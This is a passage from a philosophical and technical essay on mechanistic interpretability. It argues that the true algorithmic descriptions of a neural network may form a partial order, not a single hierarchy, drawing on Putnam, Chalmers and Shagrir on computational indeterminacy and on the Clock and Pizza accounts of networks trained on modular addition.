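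But neither the left-only nor the right-only algorithm is an abstraction of the other, as long as inputs map to inputs and the output to the output. To get the left-only algorithm from the right-only one, we would have to compute L from R, because the right-only algorithm's other variables are already mapped to the left-only algorithm's inputs and output. No function of R gives L, since R is 1 for both AABB and ACBB, while L is 1 for AABB and 0 for ACBB.

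The left-only and right-only algorithms count as distinct only because a mapping between them must keep the inputs fixed. If a mapping could exchange the first pair of objects with the second, it would turn one algorithm into the other. With the inputs fixed, each algorithm describes a different part of the network's computation.

Suppose one group of neurons in a network carries L, another carries R, and the output depends only on whether the two agree. All three algorithms then describe the network correctly, and the single-hierarchy assumption fails even though the network has a single output. This situation is plausible because Geiger and colleagues found that a trained network matched the both-equalities algorithm with an IIA of 1.00.

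As with XOR, a conflict would require a stronger claim, such as that the network has compared w with x by the halfway layer but still carries y and z without having compared them. That would contradict the claim that the same layer carries only L and R. It would also reverse the order, because a layer with L, y and z distinguishes more inputs than one with just L and R.

The equality task is one example of a general pattern. Whenever an algorithm has two intermediate variables and neither can be worked out from the other, dropping each in turn produces two abstractions that do not nest. With ten such variables there are 1,024 ways to choose which to keep, and only about 11% of the pairs of resulting descriptions nest. Taken literally, the single-hierarchy assumption therefore fails for almost any network that implements an interesting algorithm. Its defenders can still make the weaker claim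 that all these descriptions are partial views of one fuller algorithm.

### Levels that only partly line up

Philosophers who study levels of description have also moved away from Oppenheim and Putnam's single linear order of levels. List (2019), in *Levels*, defines a system of levels as a collection of levels with maps between them. A map from one level to another means that the facts at the lower level fix the facts at the higher one, which philosophers call supervenience. List requires that maps can be chained together, that every level has a map to itself that changes nothing, and that there is at most one map from any level to any other.

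These conditions make the collection a preorder. If level A fixes level B and B fixes C, then A fixes C. However, two levels may have no map between them in either direction. Two distinct levels may also fix each other, as when two languages describe the same possibilities in different words. In a partial order, such levels would have to be the same level.

List argues that a linear hierarchy of levels with a fundamental level at the bottom is a special case. Biological and geological facts may both supervene on physical facts, but neither determines the other. A hierarchy can also have a bottom without being linear, like a tree that branches upwards from physics, or be linear without having a bottom, like a single chain that descends forever. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022), a later paper, draws the same conclusion for levels of description, which it treats as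 different ways of grouping one set of possibilities.

List's framework allows branching but does not show that any particular network has it. It also sets weaker requirements for a level than causal abstraction does. In the twelve-state counter, the remainder modulo 5 is a function of the count, so it qualifies as one of List's levels, even though its current value does not determine its next one. Some of the branching in List's order therefore comes from descriptions that are not true of the system in the sense of causal abstraction.

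Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, correct List's claim that we can always construct a hypothetical lowest level, at least mathematically, for a system that lacks one. The construction requires each pair of levels to have a suitable common level beneath it, so it fails for a system of just two levels that supervene only on themselves. They then describe a repair that List suggested to them, which is to add a new level whose states are all the pairs of one state from each original level.

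All true descriptions of a neural network have a common base, because they describe the same activations. But the proposed repair shows that pairing descriptions without regard to the underlying system can produce states that the system can't be in. Pairing the four remainders modulo 4 with the six remainders modulo 6 gives 24 combinations, and only twelve correspond to a count. For example, a remainder of 1 modulo 4 means the count is odd and a remainder of 0 modulo 6 means it is even, so they can't occur together.

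Further amendments by Dewar and colleagues carry over to networks. They allow maps that are undefined for some lower-level states, since the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere presumably determines no interesting biological facts. Similarly, an algorithm may describe a network on some inputs but not others. Dewar and colleagues also allow higher-level states that no lower-level state realises, whereas List's definition requires every higher-level state to have a realiser.

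The third amendment allows more than one map between the same two levels. Suppose one level records a numerical score for how much each person likes each option, and another records only which options each person approves of. We can turn scores into approvals by choosing a threshold, and different thresholds give different approvals for the same scores. Choosing an alignment map in interpretability is a similar decision. Two researchers can find the same algorithm in the same network through different maps, so the statement "this algorithm is an abstraction of that network" is incomplete without the map.

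### When two groupings combine

In *Software in the natural world*, Fernando Rosas and colleagues study processes that unfold over time and require a level to predict its own future, which List does not require. For any coarse description of a process, they build two predictors of the description's future. One uses only the description's own past, and the other uses the detailed past of the whole system. Each predictor treats two pasts as equivalent if they lead to the same forecast. If both predictors make the same distinctions, the coarse description is causally closed. Rosas and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the detailed past contains no additional information about the coarse future.

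They also prove that if a causally closed description depends only on the present state, its predictor is a coarsening of the predictor for the whole system. For such descriptions, simplifying the system and then finding its rules gives the same result as finding the rules and then simplifying them.

Without closure, the predictors of a process and of its coarser description may have no simple relation. In one counterexample from Rosas and colleagues, a process moves at random between states a, b and c. The probabilities for the next state are the same from a as from b, so the full process needs a predictor with only two states. A coarser description merges b and c into one state, B. Because the process can't move from c to b, the longer it has stayed in B, the more likely it is to be in c, which changes the chance of moving to a. Predicting the merged process from its own past therefore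 requires tracking how long it has been in B, which takes infinitely many states. So a coarser description can need a more complicated predictor, one that is not a coarsening of the original. Rosas and colleagues know of no simple structure that relates the predictors of all coarse descriptions.

They also claim that causally closed descriptions form a sublattice of the lattice of all coarse descriptions, meaning that combining any two of them in the ordinary way gives another causally closed description. Their proof relies on the descriptions being partially ordered, with a finest one and a coarsest one, but this is not enough to make a lattice. For example, a counter modulo 36 can be described by its remainders modulo 1, 2, 3, 12, 18 and 36. This set of six descriptions is partially ordered and has a finest and a coarsest member. The remainders modulo 12 and modulo 18 both refine those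 modulo 2 and modulo 3, but neither is coarser than the other. Because the set omits the remainder modulo 6, the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 have no coarsest common refinement within it.

Whether valid descriptions combine therefore has to be checked for each kind of system. In a deterministic system, the present state determines the next one, and a grouping of states is valid if the present group determines the next group. If two states are in the same group under each of two valid groupings, their successors are too. So the common refinement, which records a state's group under both groupings, is always valid in such a system.

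*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives the standard condition for a valid grouping of states in a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. All states in a group must have the same probability of leading into any given group. In a textbook example about the weather in the Land of Oz, we can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" because a nice day is equally likely to follow either.

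Two groupings can each meet this condition while their ordinary common refinement fails it. For example, a machine might have three bits, A, B and C. At each step it sets A by tossing a fair coin. It then sets B equal to the new A if C was 0, and to the opposite of the new A if C was 1. Finally, it sets C by another fair toss. The next A is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever state the machine is in, so knowing more about the state would not improve a forecast of A. The same is true of B. But whether the next A and B will agree depends on the present value of C, which can't be inferred from the past or present values of A and B. So a description that tracks only A is causally closed, as is one that tracks only B, but a description that tracks both is not. This contradicts the claim that closed descriptions form a sublattice.

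A weaker result holds for Markov chains with finitely many states. If two groupings meet the probability condition, so does their finest common coarsening, because any two states that share a group in either grouping lead into each merged group with the same probability. A coarsest *valid* common refinement therefore always exists. It is the finest common coarsening of all the valid groupings that refine both, including the full state. The valid groupings therefore form a lattice, but their common refinements can be much more detailed than expected. For the three-bit machine, the only valid description that includes both A and B is the complete state.

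A network's arithmetic is deterministic once its weights and inputs are fixed, so this problem need not arise within a single run. Randomness enters when a description leaves out some of the inputs, or when a language model samples its next word and then takes that word as input.

### Combining algorithms with separate variables

Causal models are harder to combine because it must be possible to intervene on each variable separately. Some results concern only which variables influence which. For the acyclic groupings that Madaleno and colleagues study, the ordinary common refinement is always acceptable, but the common coarsening may be coarser than expected. With chance, the coarsening is safe and the refinement is not.

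The acceptable groupings in their five-variable example also do not all nest. X1 influences X2, X2 influences X5, and X2, X3 and X4 influence one another in a loop. A grouping without cycles has to keep the loop together. Two of the four acceptable groupings have exactly two groups: one separates X1 from the other variables, and the other separates X5 from the rest. Neither is coarser than the other, and their common refinement has three groups, X1, the loop and X5. These results concern the arrows of a graph. They do not cover merging the values of a variable, or whether the functions in a combined algorithm match the network's.

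When two descriptions use the same underlying states, their variables constrain each other. A causal model of the twelve-state counter can't have one variable for the remainder modulo 4 and another for the remainder modulo 6, because we could then set the first to 1 and the second to 0, and no count has both remainders. The combined description needs a single variable with twelve values.

The arrows missing from a causal graph imply that some variables are independent once we know others, and researchers usually want a graph that implies exactly the independences that hold. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general no such graph exists when some variables are functions of others. One example has three variables: a list of numbers, their average, and the average plus random noise. The list tells us nothing more about the noisy average once we know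 the true average, and neither does the true average once we know the list. A graph that implied both facts would also imply, falsely, that the noisy average is independent of the list and the true average together. So a researcher with two true descriptions of a network can't simply pool their variables in one causal graph and expect its arrows to represent every independence correctly. The paper proposes a different kind of model, which starts from independent factors and treats any function of them as a variable.

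*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) studies which joint models are consistent with several causal models that have overlapping variables. In one example, a model of a forest includes hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes. Another includes wolves, eagles and squirrels, and separates red deer from fallow deer. The paper combines the two by mapping each into part of a coarser model that has a single variable for deer. The coarser model covers the whole forest but discards the detail on which the two models differ, so it is not a common refinement.

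Even when two true algorithms have their variables in separate neurons, the algorithm that simply combines them may be false. Suppose a network for the equality task has one neuron that carries L and another that carries R. Its output neuron reads both, along with the four objects. It normally outputs whether L equals R, but it gives the opposite answer if *both* neurons have the wrong value for those objects. On ordinary inputs, both neurons are correct. If we change only the L neuron, the R neuron is still correct, so the output matches what the left-only algorithm predicts. Likewise, if we change only the R neuron, the output matches what the right-only algorithm predicts. Both algorithms are therefore exactly true of this network. But if we take the input AABB and set both neurons to 0, the both-equalities algorithm predicts "true" and the network outputs "false".

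The left-only and right-only algorithms still have a common refinement for this network, but its last step needs the original objects as well as L and R. Testing one variable at a time would never detect this dependence. The definition of IIA that Geiger and colleagues use allows several source inputs at once, one for each variable, and a test of that kind would detect it.

### The common refinement as the one true algorithm

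If several true descriptions don't nest, a defender of the single-order view can still combine them and call the result the network's algorithm. This works well for a network that computes L and R and then compares them. The left-only and right-only algorithms are fragments of the both-equalities algorithm, which is short, easy to follow and more informative than either. Someone who found only one fragment would have an incomplete account of the network, and finding the other would complete it without contradicting the first.

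Combining descriptions can also undo all the simplification they achieved. The modulo 4 and modulo 6 descriptions of the counter combine into the counter itself. The two groupings for XOR combine into one that separates all four inputs, and the coins A and B of the three-bit machine combine only in its complete state. In each case the common refinement is true but no simpler than the original system. The full network is always a true description that covers all the others, so the fallback works only if there is also one much simpler than the network.

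A large common refinement can still be easy to understand if it splits into independent parts. A counter modulo 210 has exact descriptions modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7, with 17 states between them, and their common refinement has 210 states. But this refinement is the four small counters running side by side, and we can set each one independently, so a person can understand it from its parts. The twelve-state counter likewise splits into a counter modulo 4 and a counter modulo 3, which is a better explanation than the overlapping pair modulo 4 and modulo 6. A counter modulo 8 does not split this way, because its smaller exact descriptions, modulo 2 and modulo 4, nest.

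The fallback is therefore most convincing when the common refinement divides into parts that work independently. The single-hierarchy assumption also fails most plainly in those systems, since each part on its own is a true description that does not nest with the others.

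## The case that a system does not settle which algorithm it runs

The counter modulo 12 has six exact groupings, and which six is an objective fact. But some philosophers of mind have argued that the physical facts about a system do not determine which computation it performs. Most of them were asking whether a mind could be a computation, and their examples are rocks, walls and logic gates. Their arguments concern mappings from physical states to the states of an algorithm, though, so they also apply to neural networks.

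### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a finite set of states with rules for which state comes next. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the proof and then criticises it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

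Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Suppose it passes through states s1 to s7 in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. We can define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the sequence of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind, because we can group the minutes to fit its sequence of states.

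Putnam recognised that inputs and outputs restrict this method, since a rock can't take in numbers and return their sum. He therefore drew a narrower conclusion for automata with inputs and outputs, that a system implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. This would still be a serious problem for interpretability, because any network that computes XOR would implement the OR/AND algorithm, the first-only/second-only algorithm and every other algorithm for XOR, whatever its hidden layers did.

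John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less detailed argument. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, because under a suitable interpretation some pattern of events in the wall matches the program's structure. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets the system.

### Chalmers's reply

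Putnam's mapping covers only a trace, the sequence of states the rock actually went through on one run. Chalmers requires that if the automaton's rules lead from state a to state b, the system would go to b whenever it was in a, however it had got there. The mapping must also cover every transition in the rules, including those that never come up in the actual run. The rock fails both requirements, since a slight change in its surroundings could have put it in a state outside the mapping. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) later defended a weaker version of Putnam's result that concerns only traces. A network's activations on a single input are also only a trace, so they don't determine what would happen under an intervention.

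Chalmers then shows that his two requirements are easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate sequence of clock states, so there are enough states to represent the parts of the automaton that the actual run never reaches. Such a system implements every automaton without inputs. To cover automata with inputs, we add a memory that records every input so far. This record determines which state the automaton would be in, so the mapping can pair the system's state with that one. By this standard, a machine that always outputs 0, once it has a dial and a memory, also implements an automaton that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

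Chalmers solves this by giving the states internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state has several components, each with its own value and its own rule for the next value. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. A memory in each region is no longer enough, because changing one region while leaving the others alone produces combinations for which the memories give the wrong next values. To give the right ones, every region would have to record the previous contents of all the regions. No actual rock does this, since with three components the system would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, with variables in place of components and interventions in place of recombined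 values.

The reply leaves some questions open. The exploding system is logically possible, though impossible in practice, and Chalmers thinks it should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but does not work out the details. He also worries that requiring components to occupy separate regions is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves values from place to place. But if components may overlap freely, the requirement becomes as weak as it was for automata without structure.

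This last problem matters for trained networks because their variables usually overlap in the same neurons until researchers recode the activations. Geiger and colleagues point out that a recent theorem about unrestricted recodings revives Putnam's conclusion for networks.

Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several automata and that our purposes may decide which one we cite. But he holds that whether a system implements any given automaton is an objective question.

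### A gate that is both AND and OR

Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), accepts Chalmers's conditions and describes a device that meets them in two different ways. The device is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

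| Input 1 / Input 2 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **High** | Medium | Medium | High |

Suppose we call both low and medium 0, and call high 1. The output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we instead call low 0, and call both medium and high 1, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR.

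Both groupings join neighbouring voltages, apply the same rule to inputs and outputs, and can be used to predict what the gate would do for any inputs, unlike Putnam's lists of unrelated states. Of the five ways to group three voltage levels, four are exact: the AND grouping, the OR grouping, the one that keeps all three levels separate, and the one that joins all three. The fifth joins low with high. It fails because it treats high and low inputs as the same, but two high inputs give a high output while a high and a low input give a medium one.

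The AND and OR groupings do not nest. A 0 in the AND grouping could be low or medium, which the OR grouping separates, and a 1 in the OR grouping could be medium or high, which the AND grouping separates. The coarsest grouping that refines both is the gate with three levels, and the finest grouping that coarsens both merges all three levels, so it keeps no information.

No measure that depends only on the gate's causal structure can choose between AND and OR. If we exchange low and high throughout the table, the table stays the same, but the AND grouping becomes the OR grouping, so any such measure must give the two groupings the same score. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, concede that labels such as 0 and 1 depend on an observer, but argue that a system's own dynamics can select the right level of detail. One measure they mention scores a description by how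 well interventions on its states distinguish between the states that follow. It too must score the AND and OR groupings equally, although it could give the three-level description a higher score.

Exchanging 0 and 1 turns AND into OR and OR into AND, so the two may differ only in name. Shagrir's second gate computes a pair of functions without this symmetry. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. It computes XOR if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium counts as 1 too. XOR gives 1 for two of the four pairs of bits and 0 for the other two, while OR gives 1 for three and 0 for one, so no renaming turns one into the other.

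These gates can serve as parts of larger machines. If we feed the same two inputs to both of Shagrir's gates, then under one grouping the pair adds two binary digits, with AND producing the carry and XOR the last digit. Under the other grouping, the same pair is two OR gates. The grouping has to stay the same throughout the machine, but this is not much of a restriction. In the earlier paper *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012), Shagrir combines different kinds of gate into a chain that performs AND four times under one grouping and alternates between AND and OR under the other. He claims that for any automaton, someone could build a machine that implements both it and a different automaton with as many gates, but not that every system is like this.

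Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate these cases from cases where only the interpretation changes. For example, a gate might output a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. It computes AND if high means "true" and low means "false", and OR if the meanings are swapped. Similarly, a slide rule physically adds lengths, but the lengths stand for logarithms, so the user reads off a product.

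In the ordering of abstractions, the two readings of the two-level gate are the same description under two names. People who count them as two computations find ambiguity almost everywhere. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), Fresco, Copeland and Wolf calculate how many Boolean functions stay the same when we exchange true and false throughout. With five inputs, only one function in 65,536 does. The three-level gate is the harder problem, because its two groupings keep different information.

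### Finest structure, surroundings or content

If the gate's causal structure favours neither AND nor OR, we can refuse to choose between them or choose on other grounds. Joe Dewhurst (2018) refuses to choose, and identifies a device's computation with its physical description in volts. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions. Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2018) avoids this objection by distinguishing the three levels without specifying that they are voltages, which gives the common refinement of AND and OR.

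Shagrir replies that Coelho Mollo's criterion still counts devices as different too easily. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few of them distinguish an extra voltage level. Engineers would still treat them all as the same kind of computer, and computing AND would still explain how each one senses. This is a good objection to classifying devices by their finest structure, but a weaker one to describing a single network that way. The drawback there is that the finest structure may be the whole network.

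Others use what surrounds the device to decide what it computes. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Computation without Representation*, argues that a computation's identity depends on its function in a mechanism and not on what its states represent. For example, if the gate's output controlled an arm that moved only when the output was high, that would be a reason to say the gate computes AND. Shagrir answers that the arm might make a large movement for high, a medium one for medium and none for low. We would then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as moving, which is the original choice again.

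The surroundings of a component inside a network include the later layers, and experimenters can test how those layers respond to it. Suppose a neuron adds two bits, so its activation x is 0, 1 or 2. A threshold between 1 and 2 gives AND, and one between 0 and 1 gives OR. If the next layer receives only max(0, x − 1), then 0 and 1 have the same effect, and only the AND reading captures what the network uses. If later layers respond differently to all three values, both readings remain available. Experimenters can't run this test on the network's final output, because no layer follows it.

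Shagrir's own solution is that the content of the states, meaning what they stand for, determines what the gate computes. If low and medium voltages both stand for apples and high voltages stand for oranges, the gate computes AND. The same gate computes OR in a device where medium voltages stand for oranges instead. The computation depends only on which states share the same content, so replacing apples and oranges with green and red would not change it.

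Shagrir also considers a gate whose content and surroundings support different descriptions. Low output stands for apples and the other two levels stand for oranges, but only high output moves the arm. OR then explains how the device sorts fruit, and AND explains when its arm moves. Shagrir concludes that content determines which function the gate computes when we want to explain the sorting. The example shows equally well that the two descriptions answer different questions.

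Content is also hard to apply to the hidden layers of a network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that internal states often have their content because of their causal role in an algorithm. If that is right, we need to know the algorithm before we can assign the content, so content cannot help us choose between algorithms.

Fresco and colleagues don't think the ambiguity needs a solution, but they argue that it can leave an explanation incomplete. If a scientist explains an animal's behaviour by saying that some neurons compute a function f, and the same neurons could equally be computing g, the scientist also has to give a reason to prefer f. Their example is a locust neuron that detects approaching objects. Its final stage can be described as adding its inputs, or as multiplying two quantities whose logarithms are its inputs. To decide between these descriptions, a scientist has to look beyond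 the inputs and outputs of that stage.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir are also optimistic. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, they argue that scientists can single out one computational description using the methods they already use to choose between physical hypotheses.

### Two patterns with different errors

All the descriptions of Shagrir's gate are exact, whereas descriptions of trained networks usually have exceptions. In his essay "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail, even if the description makes some mistakes. He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars in which random noise has flipped some of the dots. One observer might describe a picture as simple bars with a fair amount of noise, and another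 as a more complicated pattern with less noise. Both can predict the dots better than chance.

Dennett's main interest was in beliefs. Two interpreters might explain someone's behaviour by attributing different beliefs to them, and both accounts might predict well but fail on different occasions. Dennett held that both accounts could then describe real patterns, and that no deeper fact would settle which beliefs the person really had. The interpreters would disagree even about which behaviour was pattern and which was noise.

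The same thing can happen with a network. Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no" to each number from 1 to 20, and answers "yes" only to 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The description "it detects odd numbers" matches every answer except those for 1 and 15. "It detects primes" matches every answer except those for 2 and 9. Both descriptions fit 18 of the 20 answers, but they disagree about which answers are mistakes.

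These descriptions give different answers for four of the numbers, and both are false as exact claims but true as approximate ones. So Dennett's view allows two conflicting descriptions of the same network to both be approximately true, whereas two exact descriptions of the same network cannot contradict each other.

Dennett's two interpreters could only observe behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers can also intervene. If changing only the network's representation of a number's last binary digit reversed most of its answers, that would favour the odd-number description. New inputs could also help, because the descriptions predict different answers for 21, 25 and 27. So when two descriptions fit one set of data equally well, that is only weak evidence that no further test could distinguish them.

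### Judging an explanation by its use

Pragmatists about explanation accept that several descriptions are true and ask which is useful. Papayannopoulos and colleagues list several philosophers who hold that scientists' explanatory aims determine which computation is relevant.

Geiger and colleagues develop such a view for neural networks. Their definition of implementation rules out very little by itself, and they place the stricter requirements on explanation. Their test case is a variant of the circuit that checks whether two comparisons agree. The variant computes the first comparison, B1, and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without computing the second comparison, B2. But B2 is 1 exactly when B1 equals the final answer, so one can recover B2 from the circuit with a suitable recoding. On their definition, the variant implements the original algorithm, although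 setting B1 to a chosen value requires changing several of the circuit's functions at once. They think people are reluctant to accept this because the algorithm would be a poor explanation of how the circuit works.

In their view, how good an explanation is depends on who needs it and for what. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and they usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds at the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect success with pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". A mapping that has little to do with how the system works may fit all the data so far without helping researchers predict new cases like this.

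On the pragmatic view, our purposes determine what we ask about a network. Someone who wants to predict its answers may need a different description from someone who wants to alter one of its intermediate steps. But whether a description predicts new answers correctly is a fact about the network, so this view does not let us choose whichever algorithm we like.

### Every algorithm, a few, or one for a purpose

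These arguments support three different conclusions, which are easy to confuse because each implies that a system does not have one algorithm in its own right.

Putnam and Searle argue that a system implements every algorithm, or at least every algorithm with the right inputs and outputs. Their arguments work only if a mapping can group the system's states in any way. The arguments fail under Chalmers's requirements for any physical system we are likely to encounter, as long as the parts of the algorithm correspond to separate parts of the system.

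Shagrir's gate supports the conclusion that a system may implement several algorithms equally. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) describes a system as indeterminate if it could be computing any of several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which. Low and high are symmetric in the three-level gate, so its causal structure cannot determine whether it computes AND or OR. Dennett's essay supports a similar conclusion about imperfect descriptions, but evidence can often settle the choice between those.

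The pragmatic view supports the conclusion that one algorithm is privileged only relative to a purpose. Replies that appeal to a device's surroundings or content also rely on something outside the device to single out an algorithm. But Piccinini and Shagrir would not call this a purpose, since they think a device's function or content can be a fact about the world, regardless of what an observer wants from the device.

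The claim that a system implements a few algorithms equally neither implies nor follows from the claim that its true descriptions form a partial order. Descriptions can form a partial order even if one of them is the computation the system really performs. Coelho Mollo could accept that AND and OR are incomparable and still say that the gate really computes the three-level function. Conversely, the exact descriptions of a counter modulo 8 form a single chain, and someone could still hold that the counter implements all of them equally.

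The two claims also differ over what remains to be explained once we have found both AND and OR in the gate. If we claim only that descriptions form a partial order, nothing remains, because both descriptions are true and the three-level table shows how they are related. Someone who thinks a device must compute one particular function still has to say which one, and nothing inside the gate determines that.

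## Rival accounts of networks trained on modular addition

Researchers often train small networks on modular addition because they can check every possible input. Since 2023 they have published several rival accounts of how these networks compute the sum. They disagree about whether the accounts describe different algorithms, one algorithm at different levels, or one algorithm that earlier work got wrong.

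### Adding angles by multiplication

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer turns each input into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attention step then mixes the embeddings, using weights that can depend on the inputs, and a hidden layer of neurons computing max(0, x) processes the mixture. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon fitted those pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the others right, a delay called grokking.

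In their account, the embedding first places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the frequency. On an ordinary clock p is 12 and k is 1, so each number sits 30° beyond the last. The network then finds the point at the angle w(a + b), using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

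sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Both identities multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit:

logit(c) = cos w(a + b − c)

The score peaks at 1 when c is the correct sum. Neighbouring points on the circle have scores almost as high, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct sum.

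The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum cut the test loss by about four fifths. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Along certain directions in the hidden layer, activity followed cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention step and the hidden layer together, but did not work out how the hidden layer performs its part.

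### Averaging two points on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and proposed a rival. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had fixed, equal attention weights, so before the hidden layer it could add the two embeddings but not multiply them.

The rival algorithm, the Pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points. The coordinates of the midpoint are

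½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, or in the opposite direction if the shared factor is negative, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The hidden layer doubles the angle and keeps the distance. Doubling gives w(a + b) in both cases, because opposite directions differ by half a turn and twice that is a full turn. The logit is then

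logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

which is the Clock's logit multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies 87% of the way from the centre to 2 o'clock, and doubling 2 gives their sum, 4. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on the clock. Their midpoint lies halfway from the centre to 8 o'clock, and doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 on the clock. All pairs that sum to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and the lines for the different sums cut the disc into slices, hence the name.

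The method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The hidden layer therefore receives the same point for both pairs, so the network cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10, at this frequency, whereas a Clock network could.

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle. Modulo 59, the midpoint of the worst pairs is 2.7% of the way from the centre to the rim. In exact arithmetic this would be enough, because multiplying every score by the same small positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest, but small errors elsewhere in the network can outweigh such a weak signal. Other frequencies help, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. For each of its three main circles, Model A had a second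 circle at twice the frequency, where points nearly opposite on the first circle nearly coincide.

### The measurements that separated the two models

Zhong and colleagues first measured how each logit responds to a small change in each of the two embeddings. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so both responses are the same. In the Clock, the response to a change in one embedding depends on the other embedding. Gradient symmetricity, the average cosine similarity between the two responses, was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

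A second measure, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for most of the variation, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

They also cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time. Model A then got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's single-circle logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

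The Clock and Pizza formulas overlap, so that 75% is not partial support for the Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of their variance. (Algebra gives the same figure, 8/π², if all the angles are spread evenly.) The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for their network is therefore more than a pure Pizza would produce, but it does not establish a Clock. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, report that the full logits of supposed Pizza networks lie closer to the Clock formula, because secondary frequencies at twice the main ones compensate where the midpoint is near the centre.

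The architecture influences which pattern appears but does not determine it. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, Pizza-like networks dominated when attention was weak and Clock-like ones when it was strong. But after several tries, they also obtained a Pizza pattern in a wide network with full attention. Another network that ended up Clock-like went through a Pizza-like stage early in training. Both accounts cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which by their criterion were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones.

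### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had run every input and confirmed that the hidden layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so, in one constant-attention network that they examined closely and in 150 others. Nearly every neuron in these networks works at one frequency, so the neurons fall into clusters by frequency. In most neurons, that frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in the input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights.

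Within a cluster, each neuron has its own phase φ, an offset round the circle. Apart from the distance factor, which is the same for the whole cluster, the neuron receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), and its weight on candidate c follows cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is thus twice the input phase. Since the phases are spread roughly evenly, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

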